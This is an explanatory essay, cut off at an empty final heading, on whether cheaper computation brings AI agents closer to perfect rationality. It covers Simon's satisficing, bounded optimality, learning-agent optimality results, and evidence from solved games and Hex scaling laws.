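# Whether cheaper computation relaxes AI systems' bounds when tasks and environments grow harder too

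## What would it mean for an AI system's bounds to relax?

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Because it has limited computing speed, memory and time, it usually cannot work out which action is best. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists study this problem as *bounded rationality*. Herbert Simon, a social scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, introduced the term in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, and it now covers a wide range of theories.

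If an agent settles for less than the best option because finding the best takes too much computation, cheaper computation might be expected to stop it settling. The opposing view, which draws on Simon, is that an agent's limits depend on both its computing power and the difficulty of its problems, and that the problems get harder too.

Both sides measure agents against *perfect rationality*, which means always taking the action with the highest expected utility given the available information, however much computation it takes to find that action. Expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A perfectly rational agent uses everything it knows, but it can still be badly informed and lose. Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, describe AI researchers as trying to build a synthetic version of this ideal.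 Its most complete mathematical form is an imaginary agent called AIXI, which *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives each program of length ℓ bits a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. It then follows the policy with the highest expected total reward under these weights. The definition sets no limit on computation, and no real machine could do the computing it requires.

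### Settling for good enough

Simon's alternative was *satisficing*, which means searching until an option meets a preset standard, called the *aspiration level*, and then stopping. He set this out in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). In one of the paper's examples, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything less as unsatisfactory. The seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each one before seeing the next.

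In an appendix, Simon worked out that the best acceptance price on any day equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offer and choosing well on every later day, so the calculation starts with the last day and works backwards. Suppose the seller has three days left and gets one offer a day, with every price between $10,000 and $20,000 equally likely. On the last day the seller must take whatever comes, which is worth $15,000 on average, so on the second day the seller should accept anything above $15,000. A seller who reaches the second day and follows this rule can expect $16,250 on average, which is therefore the best acceptance price for the first day.

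The arithmetic is easy, but Simon pointed out that it requires virtually complete information about how likely each offer is, which is hard to get. A seller without that information starts with a high price, watches what offers come in and adjusts. Cheaper computing would make the arithmetic free, but the seller would know no more about the market.

In the 1955 paper, aspiration levels also change, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find. A more persistent searcher responds to failure by considering more options instead of lowering the standard. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) conceded that in the long run this kind of choice might be equivalent to optimal choice, "taking the costs of search into account". If search costs fall towards zero and aspirations keep rising as good options get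 easier to find, a satisficer could drift towards the optimum without anyone redesigning it.

The lecture also describes two ways to settle for less than the true optimum. A decision maker can find the exact optimum in a simplified world or a good-enough choice in a more realistic one. Simon had helped develop a method of the first kind, for planning a factory's production when demand is uncertain. If we assume all the costs are quadratic functions, the best decision rule is linear and needs only the average forecast of sales, so it is quick to compute. The rule is optimal for the simplified factory, which only approximates a real one. An agent can therefore find the exact optimum in its own model and still choose an action far from the best one in the real world. Extra computing power may go into a richer model instead of a better optimum.

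### The two blades

In 1955 Simon treated limits on computing capacity as constraints inside the chooser, like an animal's top running speed, and left discussion of the environment to a sequel. In that sequel, published in 1956, he added that organisms can get by with simple methods partly because features of their surroundings make choosing easier.

Twenty years later, the emphasis had shifted to how people's abilities and their environment fit together. Simon argued in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) that people cannot find the optimal solution to most real problems, and called this "a fact about the relation" between an enormously complex world and people's modest capacity to process information. Computers matter because they "enlarge a little bit the realm" in which people can match the complexity of their problems, but people soon find themselves outside it again,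 as with the travelling-salesman problem of finding the shortest route through many cities.

The best-known wording came later, in Simon's *Invariants of Human Behavior* (1990), which describes rational behaviour as the work of a pair of scissors. One blade is "the structure of the task environments" and the other is "the computational capabilities of the actor" (quoted in Todd and Gigerenzer, 2003, *Bounding rationality to the world*). A *task environment* is the part of the world that matters to the agent's goal, including the options, the obstacles and the other agents it must deal with.

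An AI system's bound is a relation between its computing power and its task. Noughts and crosses has nine squares, so there are at most 362,880 orders in which the players can fill them. A laptop can follow every one to its end in about a second, so its computing power hardly limits it at this game. If the same laptop had to set prices for a shop with twenty products, each of which could sell at any of ten prices, there would be 10^20 possible price lists. Checking them all at a billion lists a second would take about three thousand years.

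Setting prices is the easy part. Simon (1996) notes in *The Sciences of the Artificial* that a real firm must also decide on the quality and assortment of its products, which new ones to invent, how to schedule the factory, and how to market the results. It does all this with only a rough guess at how sales respond to price. These decisions are much harder than noughts and crosses, even though the laptop is just as fast.

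The number of options doesn't reliably indicate how hard a problem is, though. If the sales of each product depended only on its own price, the laptop could set the twenty prices one at a time, with 200 checks. This shortcut fails if customers buy more butter when bread is cheap. As *From Grind to Grasp* notes, even an environment with a short description can take a great deal of computation to predict.

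Petracca (2024), in *A double-edged metaphor*, finds that Simon used the scissors metaphor flexibly, which gave rise to three versions of bounded rationality: an adaptive one, one driven by the agent's cognition and one driven by the environment. The choice of version affects what to expect from cheap computing. More capacity ought to change behaviour a great deal if the agent's cognitive limits are the main influence on it, but may change it little if the environment is. Todd and Gigerenzer prefer to look at how well mind and environment fit together. They add that simple rules can exploit regularities in the environment so well that less information and less processing sometimes give more accurate answers. In those cases, extra computing may bring no benefit.

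### Measuring a bound

The *optimality gap* is the difference between the value an agent achieves and the value a perfectly rational agent would achieve in the same task environment. If the shop makes £40,000 a year under its AI manager, and a perfectly rational manager with the same information would make £55,000, the gap is £15,000 a year.

A *binding constraint* is a limit that changes what the agent does, so that relaxing it would improve the result. If doubling the computing power would raise the shop's profit to £43,000, computing binds. If doubling it would change nothing, computing does not bind, even though profit is still £15,000 below the optimum, perhaps because the program is poor and can't use the extra power. A wide gap therefore does not prove that an agent is short of computing.

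*Slack capacity* is the computing power left over once an agent has done the task as intended. Nearly all of the laptop's computing power is slack when it plays noughts and crosses. An agent may use its slack on the task anyway, and *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) offers a way to measure this by dividing the effort the agent used by the minimum an all-knowing reference would have needed. A score of five means the agent used five times the necessary effort.

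Simon's engineering examples show how to tell whether a limit binds. He observes that a bridge under normal traffic is just a flat surface, and we learn what it is made of only when it is overloaded. Similarly, an electric motor shows its internal limits only when a task requires it to reverse faster than it can. By the same reasoning, an agent's performance on easy tasks reflects the tasks rather than its computing limits, which show up when the tasks are taxing.

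Business also provides evidence of what happens when a binding limit loosens. In his Nobel lecture, Simon reported some agreement that American firms had significantly cut their average inventories after introducing formal procedures for calculating when and how much to reorder. The firms had presumably held more stock than they needed because nobody could do the calculation. Their behaviour really changed, but they were still far from maximizing.

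*Bounded optimality* is a standard between the perfectly rational agent and the one that merely copes. An agent meets it if, of all the programs its machine can run, it runs the one that performs best in its environment. Self-Aware Systems' *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011), a set of slides by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, contains an informal version in which a designer picks the system with the highest expected utility from all those that fit within given limits of space and time. A boundedly optimal agent may still have an enormous optimality gap if its machine is weak or its environment is hard.

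### Three meanings of "cheaper"

When people say that computing is getting cheaper, they may mean that the price per operation has fallen or that agents now use more operations. Or they may mean, without quite noticing, that computing is no longer what limits those agents.

Suppose the cost of running the shop's planning software falls to a tenth. The owner could buy the same plan and keep the savings, leaving the shop's behavior unchanged. Or the owner could spend the old budget and get ten times as much search. With ten possible prices per product, that is enough to include one more product in an exhaustive search. The limit still binds in both cases. It would stop binding only if more search no longer improved the shop's results.

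Cheaper computation leads to more operations only if someone decides to buy them, and increasingly the agent helps make that decision. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes current agents as continuously deciding how much computation, information, money, risk and human attention to use in choosing what to do. Even with more operations, a limit stops binding only if the task does not outgrow the extra computing.

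### The two arguments

The argument for convergence draws on Omohundro's work. Most goals require physical and computational resources, and better outcomes usually become possible as more resources become available, wrote Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*. The slides in Self-Aware Systems' *Positive Artificial Intelligence* (2014) put it more bluntly: "New resources allow greater rationality". Spelled out in full, the argument runs:

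1. An agent does better by its own goal the closer its choices come to those of a perfectly rational agent.
2. What keeps a well-built agent from making those choices is mainly the cost of computing them.
3. The price of computing keeps falling.
4. Agents, or the people who run them, respond by using more computing for each decision.
5. More computing for each decision narrows the optimality gap, and enough of it closes the gap.
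6. So as computing gets cheap, behaviour approaches unbounded maximization.

The reply runs:

1. Whether a computing limit binds depends on the agent's capacity and the difficulty of its task environment together.
2. In most real task environments the optimum is far out of reach of any computer, present or foreseeable.
3. As capacity grows, difficulty grows too, because people give agents longer and harder tasks, the surroundings become more complex, and rivals get better machines.
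4. Difficulty grows at least as fast as capacity.
5. So the limit keeps binding, and agents keep satisficing however cheap computing becomes.

Someone who makes this reply can grant most of the case for convergence but dispute its fifth premise, which is clearly true of noughts and crosses and doubtful for the shop. Omohundro's slides are more careful than the argument people build on them. The earlier slides in Self-Aware Systems plot utility against computational resources, from an agent that always does the same thing up to one labelled "Fully Rational", and then bring in the complexity of the environment. Self-Aware Systems predicts convergence on the optimally rational system "for their resources", which is bounded optimality, and Simon's side could accept that without giving up anything. The disputed step is from the best agent a machine can run to the best possible agent.

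The first two premises of the reply are roughly Simon's, but the third and fourth go beyond him. A travelling-salesman problem does not get bigger because someone has bought a faster computer; in the 1976 essay it was out of reach from the start. The original version is therefore vulnerable to better methods and faster machines wherever a task stays the same size. The version in which difficulty grows survives such advances, but its defenders have to show that difficulty keeps pace, and the image of the scissors doesn't guarantee that it will.

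An agent can become more and more capable while remaining just as far from the optimum, if the optimum keeps receding. McSweeney recalls that in 1965 Simon expected machines to be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. That prediction was consistent with the theory, although the date was wrong.

The reply's conclusion that agents keep satisficing also does not follow from the claim that the limit keeps binding. An agent that cannot reach the maximum might still try to get as close as it can, rather than stop at a preset standard. Simon's account of the business firm is compatible with this. He wrote that the real economic actor accepts good-enough alternatives "not because less is preferred to more but because there is no choice".

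## Does bounded-optimal behaviour converge on perfect rationality as computing grows?

A bounded-optimal agent performs as well as its machine allows. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defines such agents precisely enough to work out when they become perfectly rational.

### The best program a machine can run

Russell and Subramanian distinguish what an agent does from how it does it. An *agent function* gives an action for every possible history of observations. A *program* running on a *machine* produces such a function, which depends partly on how long the program takes to calculate. While a chess program is still calculating, its action is to do nothing. Two programs that choose the same move, one in a second and the other in a century, therefore have different agent functions.

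Let E be the set of environments an agent may face, and V its expected utility. A perfectly rational agent has the function f that maximizes V(f, E) over all functions, including those that no program can produce in time. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program l that maximizes V(l, M, E) over all programs that the machine M can run, so only bounded optimality depends on the machine.

AI researchers had often aimed at *calculative rationality*, in which a program eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it started thinking. A calculatively rational chess program finds the right move, but may take 10^50 times too long. Another proposal, *metalevel rationality*, was to pick the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision, taking into account the time spent thinking. But working out which calculations are worth doing also takes computation, and is often harder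 than the original problem.

Bounded optimality avoids this trouble because the designer picks one program in advance for all the decisions the agent will face. Some program always meets the standard, since only finitely many different programs fit on a given machine. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^(2^26) programs. The one that would do best in chess tournaments is bounded-optimal for that job, even if nobody knows which it is.

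If the machine gets faster and the environments stay the same, the best program performs at least as well as before, because a fast machine can simulate a slow one. The optimality gap of a bounded-optimal agent therefore cannot grow and may shrink, but it won't necessarily close.

### What grows in "asymptotic" bounded optimality

It is usually very hard to prove that a program is the best of all those a machine can run, so Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. Let n measure the complexity of an environment, such as the number of cities a travelling salesman must visit. Let Vmin(l, M, n, E) be the lowest value that program l achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n, and let kM be the same machine made k times faster. By their Definition 13, program l is worst-case asymptotically bounded-optimal in E on M if and only if:

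∃ k, n₀ ∀ l′, n : n > n₀ ⇒ Vmin(l, kM, n, E) ≥ Vmin(l′, M, n, E)

In words, some constant speed-up k lets l match the worst-case performance of any rival program running on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments. The same k must work against every rival and at every level of complexity above n₀.

"Asymptotic" refers to unlimited growth in n, the complexity of the environment. Computing increases only once, by a constant factor, and the agent's program is compared with other programs rather than with a perfectly rational agent. The term therefore does not mean that the agent approaches perfect rationality as computing grows.

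Their Theorem 8 connects the definition to ordinary complexity theory, which counts an algorithm as optimal if its worst-case running time on large inputs is at most a constant multiple of any rival's. For tasks where a correct answer is worth less the later it comes and a wrong answer is worth nothing, the algorithms that are optimal in this sense are exactly the worst-case asymptotically bounded-optimal programs.

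Suppose no algorithm can solve a certain problem of size n in fewer than 2^n steps in the worst case, and a correct answer after T seconds is worth 1/(1 + T). A perfectly rational agent answers at once and gets 1. An algorithm that takes 2^n steps is asymptotically bounded-optimal, but on a machine that does C steps a second it gets only 1/(1 + 2^n/C). If n is 30, raising C from a million to a trillion raises the value from about 0.001 to 0.999. If n then rises to 60 while C stays at a trillion, the value falls below a millionth. The algorithm is asymptotically bounded-optimal in all three cases, so we can't tell from that property how far it falls short of perfect rationality.

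### Four times the speed

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the constant k with an agent that has three decision rules. The first takes 2 seconds and gives an answer of quality 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and gives 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and gives 0.7. A deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the agent must then act on the best answer it has so far.

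Running the first rule and then the second is bounded-optimal here. From 2 to 7 seconds the agent has an answer worth 0.2, and after 7 seconds it has one worth 0.5, so its expected score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Russell and Subramanian build a *universal program* for cases where the designer doesn't know when deadlines tend to arrive. It runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four seconds, eight seconds and so on. With these rules, it does nothing at first, then runs the first rule twice, then the third. On the original machine it would finish the third rule after 11 seconds, which is too late, and score only 0.16. On a machine four times faster, it finishes after 2.75 seconds and scores about 0.55. At every moment, its best answer on the faster machine is at least as good as the one the bounded-optimal sequence would have on the original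 machine.

A machine 1.6 times faster would have been enough in this example, but the factor of four is enough for any deadline. Because the trial deadlines double, the first trial long enough for a deadline of t seconds lasts less than 2t, and the shorter trials before it add up to less than 2t, so the total is less than 4t.

In the same example, the universal program scores 0.7 − 0.59/k on a machine k times faster, once k is above 1.1. As k grows, its score approaches 0.7, the quality of its best rule. If a perfectly rational agent would score 0.9, faster hardware alone leaves a gap of 0.2, and closing it takes a better rule.

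When the cost of delay is predictable, the universal program needs a rule for when to stop. Russell and Subramanian therefore have it satisfice, stopping once its result reaches an aspiration level. They prove that, with a suitable level, the program is still asymptotically bounded-optimal.

### The case for convergence

Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, makes the most direct case that more computing leads to full rationality. He considers "rationally shaped" systems, which approximate the fully rational action as well as their computing resources allow. He argues that as resources increase, the designs of these systems progress from fixed responses to stimuli to simple learning, then to memory of past episodes, deliberation, reasoning about their own reasoning, self-improvement and finally full rationality.

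Omohundro expects self-improvement to speed up this convergence. In a post that accompanied his *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013), he argued that systems will try to fix any irrationality in themselves, which would make rational systems "a kind of attracting surface" for systems that improve themselves.

Researchers who study human thinking use a similar limiting case. In *Humans*, the psychologist Griffiths describes resource rationality, the study of how a rational agent should act when its cognitive resources are limited, and notes that it is closely related to bounded optimality. If such an agent loses utility for every second it spends thinking, reducing that penalty to zero leaves ordinary expected-utility maximization.

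Russell and Subramanian prove that when each second of thinking lowers an agent's score by c, the best program is the single rule with the highest quality minus time penalty. Among their three rules, that is the seven-second rule at any c below 0.1, so reducing c from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the agent's net score from 0.35 to 0.63 but doesn't change which rule it uses.

Cheap computing may not remove the drawback of longer deliberation, since a delay can do harm even when the electricity is free. An essay on the website Edge gives the example of pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car, where a decision that takes more than a few seconds is useless.

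Bounded-optimal behaviour does converge on perfect rationality as computing grows if the environment is fixed and finite. If there are finitely many actions, observations and time steps, and the utilities and probabilities are computable, then a program can compute a finite table of the best action for every possible history. A machine fast enough to find each entry before the agent has to act can run a perfectly rational agent. The bounded-optimal program for that machine must do at least as well, so its optimality gap is zero. Small Hex boards are environments of this kind.

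Russell and Subramanian speculated that asymptotically bounded-optimal designs would stay stable across a wide range of machines and environments, but they excluded machines powerful enough to feasibly compute the classically optimal decision.

Omohundro estimates that straightforwardly computing the fully rational action takes around N × S^N × A^N operations, where S is the number of possible sensations, A the number of possible actions and N the number of time steps. With ten sensations and ten actions, five time steps require 5 × 10^10 operations, which take 50 seconds at a billion operations a second. Ten time steps would take about 32,000 years at the same speed. Enough computing can handle any particular N, but some larger N will always exceed it. Omohundro's progression therefore reaches full rationality only if the environment stays the same while resources grow.

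### A race between computing and the planning horizon

If environments get more complex as computing grows, convergence depends on which grows faster. For example, suppose an agent has b possible moves at each step and looks ahead by checking every sequence of moves. There are b^d sequences of length d, so C checks reach a depth of log_b C, and looking one step further takes b times as many checks.

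The agent's *planning horizon* H is the number of future steps whose consequences matter for its present choice. The search does not cover H − log_b C of those steps, or covers them all if it reaches the horizon.

If b = 10 and the search starts with a budget of a million checks and a horizon of ten steps, it reaches six steps ahead and misses the other four. The table shows how many steps it misses as computing grows, depending on how much the horizon lengthens with each tenfold increase.

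| Budget C | Depth reached | Missed if H grows by half a step | Missed if H grows by one step | Missed if H grows by two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10^10 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 10^14 | 14 | 0 | 4 | 12 |

The gap between bounded-optimal and perfectly rational behaviour closes if the planning horizon grows more slowly than log_b C, where C is the available computation and b is the branching factor. It stays the same if the horizon grows at the same rate, and widens if the horizon grows faster.

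In this model, an agent needs ten times the computing to plan one step further ahead, so computing keeps limiting it if people respond to each tenfold increase by giving it tasks just one step longer. A method that safely ignores most moves can plan further than exhaustive search on the same budget because it reduces the effective value of b. Reducing b from 10 to about 3.2 doubles the depth the agent can reach.

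Missing a step doesn't always do much harm, either. Suppose the agent gives each step 1% less weight than the one before. The steps beyond depth d then carry at most 0.99^d of the total weight, however long the horizon is. This share goes to zero as computing grows, so the agent converges on the optimum in the mathematical limit. But halving the share requires searching 69 steps deeper, which takes 10^69 times as much computing if there are ten possible moves at each step, so the improvement may be too slow for anyone to notice.

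Harder tasks can also offset gains in memory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, though both would be better off if they cooperated. If unbounded players play a fixed number of rounds, constant betrayal is the only equilibrium. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are simple machines with a limited number of internal states. If that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is also an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate. Players given more memory may no longer meet this condition, but they can meet it again if the game is made longer.

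### When the agent has to learn its environment

So far the agent has known how its environment works, or at least how likely each possibility is. An agent that has to learn this faces a further limit, which computing alone does not remove. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) considered agents that know only that some deterministic computer program generates their environment. They call an agent *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, the value of its policy approaches that of the best policy for someone who knew the environment from the start, as time rather than computing grows.

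Lattimore and Hutter proved that, for any computable discount function, no deterministic agent can approach optimal behaviour in every environment, even with unlimited computing. Their proof uses an environment with two buttons. "Up" gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives nothing, so an agent that approaches the optimum must eventually stop making long runs of "down". A second environment is identical except that a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every later press of "down". The agent never makes such a run, so it never discovers the difference. It can expect at most ½, while an agent that knew about the larger reward could expect at least ¾, even after counting the reward lost during the run.

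An agent that makes random choices can be strongly asymptotically optimal, although people sometimes summarize this result as ruling out every agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed one in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. It is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, and it explores less often over time. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores less and less often but never stops for good. Their agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, as long as it doesn't become more and more far-sighted.

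Nobody can build this agent, because no program can compute its policy. No computable agent, with or without randomness, can be strongly asymptotically optimal across all computable environments. For a deterministic program, the proof uses an environment that runs a copy of the agent's program to predict which button the agent will press, and gives a reward of 1 only for the other button. The agent always gets 0 when it could have had 1, so it falls short of optimal even on average.

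A faster machine running a more sophisticated program has the same problem, because there is an equally sophisticated environment that defeats it. Lattimore and Hutter point out that the world doesn't generally seem to be adversarial in this way, but add that an environment that is itself a learning agent could lead to "a complexity arms race without bound".

Optimal behaviour is much easier to guarantee for smaller classes of environments. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, built an agent that eventually acts optimally at every step if its environment comes from a finite list.

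The learning results also use a tougher standard than perfect rationality. A perfectly rational agent does as well as it can with the information it has, while Lattimore and Hutter compare agents with one that already knows the environment. Even AIXI, the ideal agent with no limit on computing, falls short of that standard in some environments because it stops exploring too soon. An agent could therefore converge on perfect rationality and still fall well short of an agent that knows the environment.

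### Similar value, different behaviour

People who worry about convergence usually care about what an agent will do, which is hard to predict from how much value it achieves. Suppose a perfectly rational manager would make £55,000 a year for a shop by selling cheap bread and expensive butter. Another manager might make £54,900 by selling expensive bread and cheap butter. Its optimality gap is only £100 a year, but it sets very different prices.

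Another of Lattimore and Hutter's environments, slightly adapted, illustrates the same point. One button gives a reward of ½ and the other gives ½ − ε. Their proof sets ε at ¼. If ε were 0.001 instead, an agent that always pressed the second button would lose almost no reward, yet it would never act as a maximizer would.

An agent might match a perfectly rational agent in every action except one and still lose nearly everything, if that one action is irreversible. An agent can also keep making serious mistakes forever and still be optimal on long-run average, provided the mistakes become rare enough.

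An agent can meet some standards of optimality even if it acts disastrously. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that kills itself on the first step and then gets no reward, whatever it does. This agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, because no policy could do better after the first step.

A small optimality gap guarantees the maximizer's behaviour if the gap is smaller than the best policy's lead over every other policy. If the shop's best price list earned at least £1,000 a year more than any other, a manager whose list came within £900 of the optimum would have to be using the best list. But with 10^20 possible price lists, many of the best will probably earn almost the same.

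*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines convergence in behaviour and convergence in performance separately. In the paper, a bounded agent has a finite number of internal states, each of which includes everything in its memory. Its behaviour has converged when the number of states needed to reproduce its future actions can't fall any further. A gambler who ends up playing the same slot machine forever needs only one state. The agent's expected performance may differ between visits to the same internal state, and its performance has converged when the largest such difference stops shrinking.

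Abel and colleagues prove that both quantities always converge in the limit, but either can converge first. They also show that too little memory can permanently affect performance. In one example, the learning agent lacks the capacity to represent its situation properly, and its expected performance keeps differing between visits to the same internal state. An agent that always remembers its latest observation does not have this problem in the same general kind of environment.

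Neither kind of convergence requires the agent to perform well. A gambler who settles forever on the worst slot machine has converged in both senses. Both also describe what happens as time increases while the agent's set of internal states stays fixed, so an agent that has stopped changing might still behave quite differently on a bigger machine.

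## What do games with fixed rules show?

Board games such as checkers have fixed rules, so the task environment stays the same as computers get faster, and any improvement in play must come from more computing or better programs. Some games also have a known perfect result, which lets researchers measure how far a player falls short of it.

### Working backwards from the end

Suppose two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A player who faces one or two stones can take them all and win. A player who faces three must leave one or two, and so loses. A player who faces four or five can leave three, and so wins. Working up from the smallest piles in this way, called *retrograde analysis*, gives the right result for every pile without searching forward from the start.

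The same method produces an *endgame tablebase* for chess positions with few pieces. A program lists every position with a given set of pieces and marks the checkmates as lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a lost position, and as lost if every move leads to a won position. It repeats this marking until it finds nothing new, and the remaining positions are draws. Captures and pawn promotions lead to other sets of pieces, so the program needs the tables for those sets first.

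Researchers call a game *strongly solved* if they know the result of perfect play from every position that can arise. It is *weakly solved* if they know the result from the starting position and a strategy that achieves it. In Hex, two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The first player can always win, but nobody knows a winning strategy for large boards, so these are only *ultra-weakly solved*.

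### Checkers and Othello

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. They worked backwards to find the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, and compressed the results into a 237-gigabyte database. They then searched forwards from the opening until they reached positions in the database.

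The forward search relied partly on *alpha-beta search*, which skips moves that cannot affect the result. Suppose the program has found a move that guarantees a player a draw. If it then finds that the opponent has a winning reply to another move, it can discard that move without examining the opponent's remaining replies. At best, alpha-beta examines about the square root of the number of positions in a full search, so it can look up to twice as far ahead with the same computation. Schaeffer and colleagues roughly estimated that the forward search took 10^14 steps, less than a millionth of the number of positions in the game.

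The project also shows how much time faster computers can save when a problem stays the same size. Schaeffer's team took seven years, from 1989 to 1996, to build the database of positions with up to eight pieces. When they restarted the project in 2001, the same job took a month.

Othello is far larger, with about 10^28 positions. Takizawa (2023) proved in *Othello is Solved* that it is also a draw. Takizawa divided the game into about 1.5 billion smaller problems, each starting with 36 empty squares, and solved them on a supercomputer with a modified version of the Othello program Edax. The search covered about 1.5 × 10^18 positions, which would take a single 3 GHz processor core about 1,300 years at the speed Takizawa reports. This was still far less work than earlier research had predicted, and Takizawa credits the reduction to a better search method.

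Both solutions are weak ones, so neither guarantees the best play against an opponent that makes mistakes. Takizawa's program never loses, but if the opponent blunders, it may settle for a draw where a perfectly rational player would win. A program can therefore have no optimality gap against a perfect opponent and still have one against an opponent that makes mistakes.

### Chess tablebases

Chess has somewhere between 10^40 and 10^50 positions, and nobody has solved it from the starting position. Tablebases, which store the results of perfect play, cover only positions near the end of the game. Volunteers completed the first free set for seven pieces, including the kings, in 2018. According to revoof's announcement on the chess site Lichess, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, the set covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes. The work took five months on two machines,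 one of which could run 384 threads at once. In one position, the losing side can delay White's winning capture for 1,034 half-moves.

Adding an eighth piece multiplies the number of positions by about 90, to 3.8 × 10^16. One combination of eight pieces has 87 trillion positions, a fifth as many as the whole seven-piece set, as Kirill Kryukov noted in *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), a discussion on the TalkChess forum.

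In February 2026 Lichess put part of the eight-piece set online. This part, described in Lichess' *Op1*, contains positions where a white pawn and a black pawn block each other's path to promotion. These make up 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach. The tables take up 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes). A full eight-piece set would need far more resources, and Lichess described it as not on the horizon.

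Ronald de Man, who wrote the software behind the seven-piece tables, released a program in May 2026 that can in principle build the full eight-piece set on ordinary hardware. De Man, writing as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, estimated that the tables would fill 1.5 to 2 petabytes and did not expect anyone to finish them before the end of 2030. One of the first tables, for four knights against two rooks, took less than six hours, but the largest are 48 times bigger because they have no identical pieces to reduce the number of distinct positions. De Man estimated that building all 2,520 tables on a single machine would take "many decades". Storage is also a problem, although Koistinen (2026), another programmer in the discussion, offered to host two or three petabytes.

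Each piece added to a complete tablebase multiplies the number of positions by 90, so ten times the computing and storage adds only about half a piece. Faster machines make any particular table easy to build, but tables alone will not come close to solving chess, which starts with 32 pieces.

### How much computing does a bigger board need?

A player can play well without a table of every position. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much computation good play requires as a game gets larger. Jones chose Hex because its board can be any size while the rules stay the same.

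Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, using AlphaZero, a method that teaches a neural network by having it play against itself. The network suggests moves, a tree search improves on them, and the network learns from the resulting games. The networks ranged in size from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and had them play about 700 million games against one another.

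Each version earned an *Elo rating* in these games, a score that predicts how often one player will beat another. If player A is rated D points above player B, A's expected share of the game points is 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). A player with a 400-point lead is therefore expected to win ten games for every one lost. Jones set perfect play at zero by comparing the best models with MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, so a model's rating shows how far it is from perfect play. Few other experiments can measure this distance.

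On every board, the best rating available for a given amount of training follows the same pattern. It stays level with random play at first, then rises steadily, and finally levels off at perfect play. On the rising part, Jones's fitted line is:

rating = 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430 × n − 4,400

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and n is the length of the board's side. Ten times as much computing adds about 510 points, and one more row and column subtracts 430. Perfect play therefore needs about seven times as much computing for each added row and column, since 10^(430/510) is about 7.

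A player with ten times the computing can move up about 1.2 board sizes (510 divided by 430) and stay the same distance from perfect play. The table applies Jones's line to a player whose computing grows tenfold, and shows how often that player would beat a perfect opponent.

| Computing | Board | Points below perfect play | Games won against a perfect player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 6 × 6 | 350 | 12% |
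| 10^14 | 6 × 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 10^14 | 7 × 7 | 270 | 17% |
| 10^14 | 8 × 8 | 700 | 2% |

With ten times the computing, the player reaches perfect play if the board stays the same, and needs only about half of the new computing to do so. If the board grows by one size, the player improves a little. If it grows by two, the player ends up much further from perfect play than before. These results can support either side of the argument about cheap computing, depending on how fast the board grows.

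The figure of 1.2 is approximate. Jones also rated the models by playing each against a single strong opponent, which gave noisier results and a rate of about 1.0. Jones tested only seven board sizes because MoHex could not provide perfect play on larger boards. Within that range, results from small boards predicted those from larger ones well.

The computing needed for perfect play grew much more slowly than the number of orders in which players can fill the board. They can fill a 3 × 3 board in 362,880 orders and a 9 × 9 board in about 10^120. By Jones's line, the computing needed increases about 100,000-fold between the two. A single graphics card could train a network to play almost perfectly on the 9 × 9 board in about three hours. The network must have learned regularities that let it ignore nearly all of those orders.

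Jones also reports that a player with twice its opponent's computing wins about two games in three, though the fitted line implies about 71%, since doubling is worth roughly 150 points. The player would win two in three if each side drew random numbers in proportion to its computing and the highest number won. Jones suggests that success at Hex might depend mainly on having a larger pool of strategies to draw from, but says the match may be a coincidence.

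Agents can also use computation during the game instead of in training. Jones found that each tenfold increase in training let an agent play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search during play, until almost no search was left. Cheaper computing can therefore improve an agent's decisions through more training, even if the agent does no more search when it makes them.

### Ceilings and setbacks

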